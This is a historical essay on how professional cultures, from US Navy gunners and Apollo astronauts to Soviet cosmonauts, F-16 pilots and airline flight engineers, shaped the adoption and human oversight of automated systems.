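# How professional cultures shape the adoption and oversight of autonomous AI

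## Professions, automation and oversight: the ideas needed

Automation transfers all or part of a task from a person to a machine. An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions for some time without a person directing each one. People usually keep some oversight of such a system, which means they watch it, judge its output and can correct or stop it. In skilled work such as flying, gunnery or air traffic control, the people who already do the job have a good deal of influence over whether a machine is adopted, which tasks it takes over and who oversees it. That influence is much older than computers, and one of the best-documented examples comes from the US Navy around 1900.

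### The gunfire case

The historian Elting Morison (1950) wrote the best-known account, which later became "Gunfire at Sea", a chapter of his book *Men, Machines, and Modern Times*. Before 1898 a gun pointer, the sailor who aimed and fired a ship's gun, estimated the range, cranked the barrel to the matching elevation and waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target. He had to decide to fire slightly early because a moment passed before he pressed the button. Each pointer learned his own interval through long practice, and Morison called the good ones individual artists.

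In 1898 Percy Scott, a British captain, noticed one gun pointer unconsciously working the elevating wheel back and forth to follow the target. Scott changed the gear ratio so that every pointer could do the same, remounted the telescope so that the recoil no longer drove it into the pointer's eye, and rigged up a small moving target for daily practice. This method, called continuous-aim firing, kept the gun on the target throughout the ship's roll. In 1899 five American ships, firing for five minutes each at a hulk 1,600 yards away, hit its sails twice. Six years later a single naval gunner made 15 hits in one minute at the same range. The new method made the skilled pointer's hard-won sense of timing largely worthless, although it was not strictly automation because a man still turned the wheel.

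William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned the method from Scott on the China Station in 1900 and sent 13 official reports about it to Washington over two years. At first nobody answered. When Sims began sending copies to other officers in the fleet, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the equipment, replied that American gear was as good as British, that any fault must lie with the ships' officers who trained the pointers, and that continuous aim was impossible. In the Bureau's experiment, five men at the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not keep up with a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But the Bureau ran it on solid ground, where the motion of a ship could not help the men, and some ships were already using continuous aim. Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice.

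Morison accepts the obvious reasons for the resistance. Sims was an obscure junior officer 8,000 miles away, he was criticising equipment to the men who had designed it, and the Navy had just won a war with the old gunnery (121 hits from 9,500 shots). But Morison gives most weight to the fact that a navy is a society organised around its weapons, and its members sensed, correctly, that new gunnery would change that society. Officers had not taken the gunnery officer seriously, but after 1903 he became one of the most powerful people on a ship, and the promotion lists soon reflected this.

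The story that one rebellious officer, Sims, and President Roosevelt reformed naval gunnery is probably too simple. *Laying the Groundwork for Sims* (Blackley, 2023) identifies another officer, Albert Niblack, as the first Inspector of Target Practice, and a notice from the period in the Maritime History of the Great Lakes archive dates his appointment to 1901. So the Navy had begun to inspect its own shooting before Roosevelt intervened, which weakens Morison's conclusion that no military service can reform itself.

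### Adoption slowed, redirected or distorted

Delay is the most noticeable outcome. An organisation slows adoption when it takes up a machine later than its usefulness and price would justify, as the Navy did with Scott's method. The delay was even longer for the telescope sight. Bradley Fiske, an American officer and inventor, put one on a ship in 1892, but his commanding officer condemned it as useless.

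A profession can also get an organisation to adopt a machine in a form that suits the people already there. The gunnery reform left such a choice open. A 1904 paper, *Training ranges and long range firing*, asked whether the man at the gun should be a marksman, who estimates the range, directs the setting of the sight, fires and observes the result, or a pointer, who only aims as ordered. Either role would use the same gun and telescope, but the choice would determine who exercises judgment and therefore who gets the credit.

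Adoption is distorted when an organisation acquires a machine but staffs or supervises it badly. Scott's equipment worked only with daily practice. If a captain had fitted it but left gunnery to an officer nobody listened to, his ship's scores would not have improved. Distorted adoption is the hardest of the outcomes to detect, because every inventory would list the equipment as adopted.

None of these outcomes is enough on its own to show what caused it. Before 1898, some ships carried telescopes, but pointers used them only to help estimate the range because the eyepiece hit them in the eye. To someone who didn't know this, it would look like a profession fitting a new device into its old routine.

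### Professions and what they defend

An occupation is a community of people with similar skills who do the same lasting kind of work. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick's *Professional Occupations and Organizations* defines a profession as an occupation that has persuaded others, above all the state and the public, to grant it a special standing with material and social benefits. The main benefit is control, meaning that members, rather than customers or employers, largely decide what the work is, how to do it and whether someone has done it well. Much of this theory is based on self-employed Anglo-American practitioners such as lawyers. Pilots, controllers and military officers work inside large organisations, often for the state, so their control is always partial and they have to keep negotiating it.

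The sociologist Andrew Abbott made that negotiation the centre of his book *The System of Professions* (1988). He describes professions as "somewhat exclusive groups of individuals applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases". *Army Professional Expertise and Jurisdictions* (Lacquement, 2003) quotes this description and applies it to the US Army. A profession's jurisdiction is its recognised claim to control a kind of work. Professions compete for jurisdictions, and a change in technology can start a contest by weakening an old claim or creating work that no profession yet controls. Sometimes one profession takes over work outright, as psychotherapists did with some of the clergy's work, an example from a review of Abbott's book, *The system of professions*. More often the two sides settle. Lacquement lists five kinds of settlement, and each has a counterpart when the newcomer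 is a machine and the engineers and technicians who come with it.

| Settlement | Who controls the work | Possible version with a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Full | One profession alone | Practitioners decide when the machine runs and do all the supervising |
| Divided | Two professions share it | Practitioners take some cases; engineers and the machine take the rest |
| Intellectual | One profession controls the knowledge, while many others do the practical work | Practitioners write the rules; others run the machine |
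| Advisory | One profession advises on parts of another's work | Practitioners comment on the output; others decide |
| Subordinate | Another profession controls the work, and the first does practical tasks within it | Practitioners run the machine on the engineers' instructions |

Every profession wants full, legally established control over a core area of work. Lacquement argues that for Army officers this core is the leadership of soldiers in the organised use of force. He advises the Army to defend its control of that work and to stay out of disaster relief and humanitarian aid where they need no special Army expertise. He also notes that civilian leaders, not the Army, decide the matter. Outsiders have this power over most professions, which is why disputes over machines so often go to regulators, courts or legislatures.

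While jurisdiction concerns what outsiders recognise, occupational identity is what members of a profession believe about themselves, including which tasks they regard as the real work. Andrew Nelson and Jennifer Irwin defined it as the overlap between "who we are" and "what we do" in a study of American librarians, described in the University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves*. They read 199 articles that librarians had written for one another about the internet over 22 years. According to the university, librarians first dismissed web search as a niche, then conceded simple questions to it and kept interpretation for themselves. Later they offered their expertise to the search companies, which proceeded without them, and finally they helped develop scholarly search tools. By then they saw themselves less as the person with the best answer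 and more as a guide to sources. Many librarians had already built searchable online databases much like what the search firms wanted, so ignorance cannot fully explain why they misjudged the technology. However, published articles show what librarians told each other, not necessarily what each library bought.

A status hierarchy is the ranking of jobs and people by prestige, which may differ from formal rank. When Haswell, then the Navy's only engineer, first went to sea with the engines he had built, nobody knew where he belonged in the ship's company. According to American Heritage, he got a seat in the officers' wardroom because he seemed a man of some background and his father had been in the British diplomatic service, rather than for his command of the engines.

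Sociologists disagree about where professional prestige comes from. *Work and honor in the law* sets out two theories for lawyers. One traces prestige to powerful clients, and the other, Abbott's, traces it to "pure" work close to the profession's abstract knowledge. Liu (2020), in *Professional Impurities*, doubts that purity determines prestige, since some kinds of impure work raise a professional's standing and others damage it. The disagreement matters for automation because a profession could see supervising a machine as pure judgment or as minding equipment, and its view will affect who volunteers.

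### Doing a task and supervising a machine that does it

Supervision is a different job from the one it replaces, and in some ways a harder one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing mostly on chemical plants and other process industries. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and usually also has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

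Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Skills and knowledge both fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. Operators generally have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which is harder than routine control.

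Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. A supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge calls the full monitoring task impossible.

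Bainbridge was not arguing against automation, and some of the experiments in the paper favour it. In a cockpit simulator, control was better with an autopilot, although for a single simple loop it was better by hand. The remedies are practical, such as a spell of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that isn't possible. The most reliable systems may need the most training because their operators intervene so rarely. The paper, a short synthesis of laboratory work and plant experience, gives good reason to expect failed takeovers but doesn't estimate how often they happen. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point, arguing that designers treat variability in human performance as a liability even though their own procedures and automation depend on it. Practitioners have also applied the argument to AI. *AI and the ironies of automation* discusses offices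 where AI agents do the work and a person is supposed to step in if something goes wrong.

One of Bainbridge's examples connects this to status. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge observes that skill is a large part of a worker's standing, and that workers reduced to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last symbol of that standing. But operators also need hands-on control to stay fit to take over. Those who switch to manual can be acting out of pride, prudence or both, and an outside observer will struggle to tell which.

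### Rival explanations and how to test them

Professional culture is only one possible reason for slow adoption. Cost is the most ordinary alternative. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the Navy considered fitting every gun on every ship with a new sight an unnecessary expense. But an expense looks unnecessary mainly to people who doubt the benefit, so the Bureau's culture may still have played a part. The technology may also be immature. Sims himself reported that standard American elevating gear often moved too stiffly to follow a target and that the cross wires in existing telescopes were thick enough to hide it. A captain who tried continuous aim on an unmodified gun could have concluded in good faith that the method did not work.

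Safety concerns can be justified too, and Bainbridge's argument is a respectable reason for a pilot or plant operator to resist becoming a monitor. Self-interest covers pay, posts and promotion. It overlaps with identity, but a union may defend a post for the wages alone, an accusation made throughout the long dispute over the flight engineer's seat in airliners. Scholars of the professions divide along the same line. Muzio and colleagues contrast a functionalist reading, in which barriers to entry and self-regulation serve the public, with a power-based reading, in which they serve the profession's members, though the same rule will usually support either reading.

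The explanations predict different things. If cost is the obstacle, adoption should rise when the price falls. If the technology is immature, objections should fade as it improves. People with a real safety concern should be able to say what evidence would satisfy them. If people are protecting their interests or identity, their objections are more likely to focus on the threatened tasks and to change once someone answers them, much as the Bureau of Ordnance moved from arguments about the quality of its equipment to the training of the men, and then to the laws of mechanics.

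A stronger test compares organisations that had similar technology but different professional cultures. Morison offers a small example from the steel industry. Between 1864 and 1871, ten American companies began making steel by the new Bessemer process. Nine brought over British workmen who knew the process, and one, the Cambria Company, used Pennsylvania farm boys. The nine led at first, which shows that established expertise was an asset before it became an obstacle. But the process kept changing, the British craftsmen resented each change to the technique they had mastered, and by the end of the 1870s Cambria was far ahead. The example sets only one firm against nine, however, and Morison does not compare their capital, management or markets.

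Comparing organisations is a limited test of culture's effects, because organisations with different cultures nearly always differ in mission and budget as well. The US Army and Air Force are an unusually good pair to compare because they flew similar drones under different rules about who could operate them, but they also wanted the aircraft for different purposes. Culture also changes in response to technology. Librarians' identity shaped their response to web search, and web search then reshaped their identity. Organisations can also fail to adapt without a profession being the cause. *Increased Use of Remotely Piloted Vehicles (RPVs) and Air Force Organizational Adoption* (Falzarano, 2004) cites a study of 116 new technologies in the disk-drive industry. The leading firms kept their position through nearly all of them but lost it in each of the few cases where the technology overturned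 the existing business, even though they had strong commercial reasons to want the next product. Comparing one organisation before and after it changes who may operate a machine avoids some of these difficulties, provided that the machine and its mission stay much the same.

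## Why pilots and astronauts kept tasks that machines could do

American astronauts landed on the Moon by hand although their spacecraft carried a program for landing automatically. Soviet cosmonauts of the same period had far fewer controls and needed permission from the ground to use them for anything critical. Both countries took their first crews from military pilots and gave them much the same job, so comparing the two is a fairly good test of how far a profession's culture decides what a machine does. Later, in the United States, pilots' objections shaped a system that takes control of a fighter aircraft to stop it hitting the ground.

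### From prized task to manual control

People in an occupation rank its tasks. Pilots have usually ranked handling the aircraft above watching gauges or following a checklist, with landing near the top. David Mindell's NASA chapter *Human and Machine in the History of Spaceflight* connects such rankings to skill, which takes training, earns respect and sets apart those who have it. Skilled people lose little when a machine takes over a chore, but they have a reason to press for manual control of the task that earned them respect. Designers who need their cooperation may provide that control.

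Mindell, a historian of technology at MIT, followed this process through the American space programme in *Digital Apollo* (2008). Pilots and spacecraft developers often disagreed about whether crews should be "chauffeurs" or "airmen", according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book. The astronauts came from test flying, where pilots flew new aircraft to collect engineering data. By the late 1950s test pilots had reason to worry, because the Air Force's new ballistic missiles had no pilots and the engineers who ran the missile projects had a claim to run spaceflight as well. Pilots called a passive passenger "spam in a can", a phrase quoted in Penguin Random House's summary of the book.

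Neil Armstrong and his colleagues on the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, ran simulations in which a pilot with good displays steered a multistage rocket by hand from the launch pad. Armstrong concluded that astronauts should fly the giant Saturn rocket this way. The pilots' professional pressure did not prevail in this case. Computers flew the Apollo crews off the pad, into orbit, to the Moon and home through the atmosphere, while the crews kept a share of docking and the lunar landing. Mindell accepts that there was a good technical argument for not having astronauts steer the Saturn.

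The ranking also appeared in job titles. NASA first called the three Apollo crew members Pilot, Co-pilot and Systems Engineer, then changed the titles to Commander, Command Module Pilot and Lunar Module Pilot. "Systems Engineer" described the Lunar Module Pilot's job better, because he would fly the lander only as a backup and spent the descent reading out numbers and monitoring systems.

Manual control in Mercury, the first American crewed spacecraft, had more than one cause. The capsule was fully automatic and flew without a crew before it flew with one. Yet its panel had 56 switches and 76 indicators, according to the historian Slava Gerovitch in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*. An astronaut could override the automatic system to separate from the booster, trigger the emergency escape or release a parachute. The astronauts worked closely with the engineers. According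 to *Seven Astronauts-In-Training*, a chapter of NASA's history of the project, each took a technical speciality, and Virgil Grissom's was the automatic and manual systems that controlled which way the capsule pointed.

The engineers had their own reasons to want a capable person aboard. *Machine-Rating the Men* recounts that by the middle of 1960, they had lost much of their faith in various automatic systems after having trouble with them. They began to think that training people to perfection might be simpler than building faultless machinery. Since the pilots' preference and the engineers' experience both favored manual controls, Mercury's use of them is weak evidence for the influence of either.

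Hand flying also had limits. On Gemini 4 in 1965, Jim McDivitt tried to bring his spacecraft alongside a spent booster, but flying by intuition did not work well enough, according to a discussion of Mindell's book in HuffPost's *Peculiar Books Reviewed*. A pilot who thrusts towards an object ahead in orbit climbs into a higher, slower orbit and falls behind it. Orbital rendezvous therefore needed calculation, and the astronauts accepted a computer's help with it.

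### What the computer and the commander did in a lunar landing

A small computer aboard the Apollo lunar module ran the descent as a series of numbered programs. Ragsdale explains each one in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, a memo for the designers of future landers. P63 ran first, then P64, and the commander could then choose one of three programs for the last stretch.

| Program | What the computer did | What the commander did |
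|---|---|---|
| P63, braking | Slowed the lander from about 5,560 to 450 feet per second while descending from 50,000 to 7,300 feet | Monitored |
| P64, approach | Flew to a point about 100 feet above the landing site | Looked at the site and, if he wished, moved the target with the joystick |
| P65, automatic landing | Stopped all sideways and forward motion and descended at 3 feet per second | Monitored |
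| P66, shared landing | Ran the throttle to hold the chosen rate of descent and fired the thrusters to carry out steering commands | Steered with the joystick and set the rate of descent with a switch, one foot per second per click |
| P67, manual landing | Left the throttle to the commander | Steered and worked the throttle |

All the landings used P66, which commanders usually selected at around 500 feet. NASA's checklist for the Apollo 12 crew still listed all three options, but simulations had already shown that P67 was too much work for one person. NASA eventually deleted both P65 and P67 to free computer memory.

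Even in P66, the commander's joystick had no direct connection to the thrusters. Moving it set how fast the lander rotated, and the software chose which of 16 small thrusters to fire. When he let go, the software held the lander at its new angle. Tilting the lander also tilted the main engine's thrust, which pushed the craft in that direction, while the computer adjusted the throttle to keep the descent steady. Engineers now call this arrangement fly-by-wire. "Manual" meant that the commander decided where to go and how fast to sink, and the computer controlled the engine and thrusters to carry out those decisions.

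According to the original MIT report, *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance*, the approach phase sacrificed some propellant efficiency so that the crew could see the landing site and choose another.

Armstrong's takeover from the automatic program probably prevented a crash on Apollo 11, according to Ragsdale. A navigation error had carried the lander about four miles off target, towards a steep-walled crater 620 feet across, surrounded by boulders the size of cars. Armstrong took over the steering at 700 feet, flew across the crater, engaged P66 at 400 feet and landed with about 40 seconds of propellant left. None of the later missions had a large navigation error, but every commander still took over. This was sensible because the computer could not detect boulders or slopes, but a test pilot would have wanted to do it anyway.

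Like the pilots, NASA's leaders wanted a human role in spaceflight, and they wanted the public to see it. James Webb, who ran the agency, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had argued for Apollo by saying that people in space, and not just machines, capture the world's imagination. During Apollo 11's descent, the computer raised alarms because radar data was arriving faster than it could process. MIT engineers pointed out that the crew had left on a radar they did not need for landing. Ragsdale explains that it was on in case they had to abort, and that the alarms distracted the crew but did not affect the automatic guidance. According to Mindell, NASA nevertheless presented the landing as a skilled pilot's victory over fallible automation.

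The Space Shuttle had an automatic landing system, but in 135 flights no crew used it all the way to touchdown. The third mission came closest, flying automatically to about 125 feet. When the crew then switched to manual control, the pilot's corrections set off a severe oscillation. This is a good reason not to hand over control seconds before landing, but it does not show that the automatic system would have failed. The Shuttle was also a glider with only one chance to land, so caution about an unproven system was reasonable. Still, the Shuttle landed on prepared runways with no boulders to avoid, so the pilots' professional preference for manual control is easier to see here than in the Moon landings. Air Force crews later landed drones by hand as well.

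### The Soviet comparison

Vostok, the capsule that carried Yuri Gagarin in 1961, had 4 switches and 35 indicators. In an emergency, a cosmonaut could manually point the capsule the right way and fire the rocket that brought it down. The designers were concerned that he might become mentally unstable in orbit, so they put a digital lock on the manual system and left the combination in a sealed envelope on board. Two people separately told Gagarin the combination before launch.

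Soviet cosmonauts, like American astronauts, wanted more control over their spacecraft. Alexei Leonov, who trained to land on the Moon, said that a commander in flight needed "only manual, not automatic, control". Gerovitch's *Construction of the Soviet Cosmonaut* recounts that cosmonauts also asked, without success, for manual control over the release of a backup parachute. American astronauts made the same request and got that control in the Mercury capsule. If pilots in both countries wanted the same thing, their occupational identity cannot explain why the two spacecraft differed.

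Three explanations for why Soviet spacecraft relied so heavily on automation all have weaknesses. The usual one is hardware. The Soviet rocket could lift a 4.5-ton capsule, against 1.3 to 1.8 tons for the American ones, so Soviet designers had room for duplicate automatic equipment. Gerovitch argues that they could have used the spare weight for better manual controls instead. Many Soviet participants blamed the designers' background in rocketry and nicknamed them "artillerymen". But the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had begun with gliders, and in a 1963 discussion of lunar missions an aircraft designer favoured automatic craft while a rocket designer wanted crews. The third explanation is that doctors doubted whether people could function in orbit, but the leading physician wanted Gagarin to do more.

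Gerovitch instead attributes Vostok's automation to its possible use as a reconnaissance satellite, which had to fly with nobody aboard. Korolev's bureau won approval for Vostok partly by promising that it could do both jobs. His engineers finished designing the automatic control system by early 1960 and only then looked for things a cosmonaut could do. This explains Vostok well, but Mercury was fully automatic too. Valentina Ponomareva, who trained as a cosmonaut, points out in a paper in *Computing in the Soviet Space Program* that both design teams started from the same premises, that nobody knew how well a person would function in space and that automatic guidance had already had some success on uncrewed craft.

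The two programs differed more clearly in who could influence the designers. One Soviet ministry built the spacecraft and the Air Force trained the cosmonauts, who had very little input into design. The first cosmonauts were also young fighter pilots with little engineering background, whereas the Mercury astronauts were experienced test pilots who could argue with engineers in technical terms. The programs also differed in who had authority during flight. The initial proposal for training Mercury's ground teams, which *Management Learns Its Limits* quotes, required every ground command to go through a conscious astronaut or have his agreement. Soviet rules, by contrast, required a cosmonaut to ask ground controllers before any critical action.

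Engineers had professional interests of their own. Korolev's successor, Vasilii Mishin, wanted civilian engineers from his bureau to fly, and he gradually cut the pilot's duties on the planned Soviet lunar lander. Fewer manual tasks meant less training, which allowed the engineers to compete with military pilots for the seat. Gerovitch says only that this "may have had something to do with" Mishin's decision. In another dispute, the engineer-cosmonaut Konstantin Feoktistov drew up a chart comparing the work of pilots and cosmonauts to show that flying a spacecraft did not require piloting skills. General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training, thought the same chart proved the opposite.

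The lunar lander's weight limit also worked against the supposed Soviet preference for automation. The lander could weigh only about a third as much as the American one, which at first forced the designers to give cosmonauts many more functions. A single cosmonaut would have had 15 to 20 seconds to make the landing decision, compared with two minutes for the two Americans.

Manual control saved at least one Soviet crew. In March 1965 the automatic system that should have pointed Voskhod 2 for its return to Earth shut down, and ground control told the cosmonauts to do it by hand. The designers had treated manual control as something the crew would hardly ever need, and had moved the controls to the side to make room for other equipment. To reach them, Pavel Beliaev had to take off his helmet and lie across both seats while Leonov held him in place. The crew lost time getting back to their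 seats, overshot the landing area and spent two nights in a snowy forest, but they survived.

A manual backup was useful only to crews with the practice and the authority to use it. Georgii Beregovoi failed to dock manually in 1968 because he misread the target's lights. Another crew failed in 1977 because they did not recognise a space station's docking port, which their simulator had never shown from that angle. Vladimir Shatalov docked successfully in 1969 after 800 practice runs. Later that year, an automatic approach system failed when two spacecraft were about 1,000 metres apart, and the spacecraft drifted to about 3,000 metres apart while the crew waited for permission to try by hand.

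### Stopping fighters from hitting the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force figures that attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent these crashes. Its software uses precise navigation data, a model of the aircraft's capabilities and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, though the pilot can override it.

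Pilots had good reason to fear that a system like this would endanger them and interfere with the task they prize most. They fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and a computer that mistook an attack for an accident would ruin the attack. An earlier system only warned the pilot to pull up, and a former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep remembers that it gave false alarms and that its real warnings usually came late. Pilots could ignore a false alarm, but a mistaken automatic pull-up would take control from them in the middle of a demanding manoeuvre.

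The designers answered with a rule usually summarised as "do not impede". Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, lists the requirement that the system activate only when necessary before the requirement that it prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft. Avoiding false interventions comes first because pilots who expect them are likely to override the system or switch it off, which leaves them unprotected. The system also avoids needless interventions by acting at the last moment, because by then a pilot who is alert and in control will normally have pulled up.

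The engineers used a pilot-triggered version of the recovery to decide what counted as a nuisance, which let them measure what had been a general complaint about being overruled. The pilots' objection improved the system. The engineers kept refining it after 2010, and Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes to the flight-path predictions, height margins and pilot displays that widened the protection while reducing the chance of unwanted activations.

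It is less clear whether pilots also delayed automatic ground collision avoidance. A test team flew more than 350 manoeuvres with an automatic system in 1998, yet the Air Force did not put one into regular service until 2014. Distrust may explain part of the gap, but *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, attributes the technology's eventual acceptance to cost savings. This suggests the people who controlled budgets needed persuading too.

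By September 2016 the system had four confirmed saves, according to an article summarised in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016). Lockheed Martin gives the highest published count, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both pages are undated, and parts of Lockheed Martin's were written around 2019, so the current total may be higher. In one save, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began to level the wings and pull up, and the student came round in time to pull harder and finish the recovery by hand.

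## How unions and regulators fought over the third seat in the cockpit, 1947–1981

The longest dispute over automation in American airliners was about crew complement, the number and kinds of crew members required in a cockpit. By the 1940s every large airliner had a captain and a copilot. From 1947 to 1981, pilots, flight engineers, airlines, manufacturers and the government argued over whether the cockpit also needed a third person, and whether that person should be a pilot or a mechanic. Nick Komons, the historian of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described the dispute in two 1981 articles for the agency's staff magazine, FAA World. Because the FAA was a party to the dispute, the accounts by the pilots' union and two presidential panels are a useful check on his.

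### The 80,000-pound rule

The first flight engineers were mechanics. Pan American began carrying one in 1933 on routes to Latin American airfields with poor repair facilities, where he mended the aircraft and certified it fit to fly. By 1940, when TWA put a flight engineer on its new Stratoliner, his main job was to operate controls that pilots had always worked themselves. The government had approved the Stratoliner for two pilots, so no rule required TWA to add an engineer.

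After the Second World War, airlines introduced large four-engine aircraft on domestic routes. Pilots complained that the cockpits were too complex for two people, and counted the instruments, levers, buttons, switches and dials to support their case.

| Aircraft | Items needing the crew's attention | Items left to the two pilots |
|---|---|---|
| DC-3 (two engines) | 188 | 188 |
| DC-4 | 343 | 343 |
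| DC-6 | 445 | 445 |
| Constellation | 629 | 234 |

The Constellation had the most items in the count by the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), but Lockheed had given it a separate station where a flight engineer handled 395 of them. ALPA wanted other manufacturers to add such a station. Its count was a crude measure of work because it gave a dial that a pilot checks once a flight the same weight as a lever he uses throughout a landing. The airlines replied that new devices, such as automatic carburetion, had made the pilots' job easier.

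A series of fatal crashes in early 1947 strengthened the pilots' case. President Truman appointed a board of inquiry. It advised the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which set safety rules at the time, to consider an additional crew member. In April 1948 the CAB required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner with a maximum takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds.

Weight was a poor measure of a pilot's workload, which depends on how designers arrange and automate the cockpit. A heavy aircraft with a well-planned cockpit can be easier to fly than a light one with a bad layout. At 73,000 pounds, the DC-4 was also too light for the rule to cover, though it had been involved in most of the crashes and was apparently the rule's target. FAA World suggests that the CAB probably exempted it to limit the cost to airlines. The lack of a flight engineer had not caused any of the crashes.

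The rule did apply to the DC-6, which was already flying with two pilots and had no engineer's station. American Airlines asked for an exemption, arguing that the engineer would have to sit on a folding seat between the pilots with nothing to do. The CAB answered that he could still provide an extra pair of eyes. It had justified the post as a way to relieve pilots of mechanical work, but was now defending it as a lookout's job. Under this new justification, the manufacturer and the airlines did not have to pay to rebuild the cockpit.

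### Pilots against flight engineers

The CAB did not say whether flight engineers should be pilots or mechanics. Eight airlines followed Pan American and chose mechanics, four chose pilots, and United used both. The choice also affected careers. At Delta, which used pilots, the engineer's seat became the first step towards the copilot's seat and then the captain's. Delta's president told his staff, "We must never put a board on a man's head," and its managers feared that a mechanic in that seat would keep the same status while younger men rose past him.

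ALPA had campaigned to have flight engineers in the cockpit but would not admit them as members, offering them a subsidiary union instead. Most of them refused, and in December 1948 the American Federation of Labor chartered the rival Flight Engineers International Association (FEIA). ALPA wanted engineers to be the pilots' assistants (a subordinate settlement, in the terms used earlier), while FEIA wanted the third seat to be a separate craft (a divided settlement).

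When United decided in 1955 to hire only pilots as flight engineers, FEIA struck for 51 days, and the airline broke the strike by putting ALPA members in the engineers' seats. The quarrel carried over into the cockpit, where captains on some flights ordered engineers to leave. One pilot remembered an airline where chalk marks on the cockpit floor showed each side's area of responsibility.

In 1956 ALPA opened its membership to everyone who worked on the flight deck and adopted a mandatory policy that no turboprop or jet would fly without a qualified pilot at every crew station. The first big jets were about to arrive, and a Boeing 707 or DC-8 could do the work of three DC-7s or five DC-6s with no more pilots in the cockpit. FAA World links the timing of the policy to pilots' fear of losing their jobs. ALPA argued that jets would need closer coordination among the crew and that a third pilot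 could replace a colleague in an emergency. The timing fits either motive, because the jets threatened pilots' jobs and changed their work at the same time.

A presidential board examined the arguments in 1958, when both unions were in dispute with Eastern Air Lines. FEIA wanted all flight engineers to hold a mechanic's licence, and ALPA wanted those on the new turbine aircraft to be pilots. After 27 days of hearings, Cole, Wallen and Whiting (1958), in *Report to the President by the Emergency Board*, concluded that airlines had flown piston-engine aircraft about equally safely with mechanics or pilots as flight engineers. Eastern's ground crews made and certified the repairs, so the flight engineer's job there did not require a mechanic's licence. The board's one reservation was that hostility between the unions could undermine cooperation in the cockpit.

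For jets, however, the board sided with the pilots. A jet had no propellers or cowl flaps to manage, many of its systems were automatic, and designers had moved the fuel and fire controls to the pilots' panel. The pilots would be flying faster and higher, with less time to make decisions, and a sudden loss of cabin pressure could knock them out within seconds. The board reasoned that they needed someone who could relieve them at the controls. It proposed that Eastern pay for its engineers' pilot training and protect their existing jobs on piston and turboprop aircraft.

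This was a forecast, since no American airline had yet carried passengers on a pure jet. The chairman, David Cole, may also have had friends in ALPA. Hopkins (2000) writes in *Flying the Line Volume II*, a history ALPA published, that an arbitrator named Dave Cole, apparently the same man, helped the union avoid expulsion from the American Federation of Labor in 1955. That does not make the board's reasoning wrong, and its account of the disappearing tasks was specific enough for anyone to check.

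Several airlines gave the third seat on their jets to mechanics anyway. American did so first, and then agreed with ALPA to carry a third pilot as well, to avoid a pilots' strike that would leave its expensive new jets idle. The fourth man in the cockpit sat in an observer's seat without meaningful duties and was paid as a working crew member. People called him the "featherbird", after featherbedding, the practice of keeping paid posts that have no necessary duties. The accusation was fair in his case, because the airlines had added him only to keep the peace between two unions.

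Removing the non-pilot flight engineer from the cockpit took nearly six years. According to the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), a 1961 ruling gave pilots the third seat at one airline and set off labour action at others. President Kennedy then appointed a commission under Nathan Feinsinger to sort out the unions' rights. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) sped up the process by crossing the picket lines of the Flight Engineers' International Association (FEIA) and taking the strikers' seats. By the end, when manufacturers were learning to build jets that needed only two crew members, ALPA controlled the third seat at all but four American airlines.

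### The workload rule and the 737's third pilot

In 1965 the FAA, by then the rulemaker, replaced the 80,000-pound rule with a standard based on workload. For each new type of aircraft, the manufacturer proposed a minimum crew and had to show that this crew could do the work safely. The FAA considered tasks such as navigation and avoiding collisions, the number, urgency and complexity of the crew's procedures, and how easily the appropriate crew member could reach each control. A manufacturer could now eliminate the third seat by automating the engineer's tasks or making them simple enough for the pilots. The FAA soon approved two small jets, the Douglas DC-9 and the British BAC-111, for two pilots.

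The old limit may have influenced the DC-9's design. Hopkins found an early company newsletter that put the aircraft's weight at 78,500 pounds, although the DC-9s Delta received weighed well over 80,000. He suspects Douglas was trying to stay under the limit but doubts anyone will ever know.

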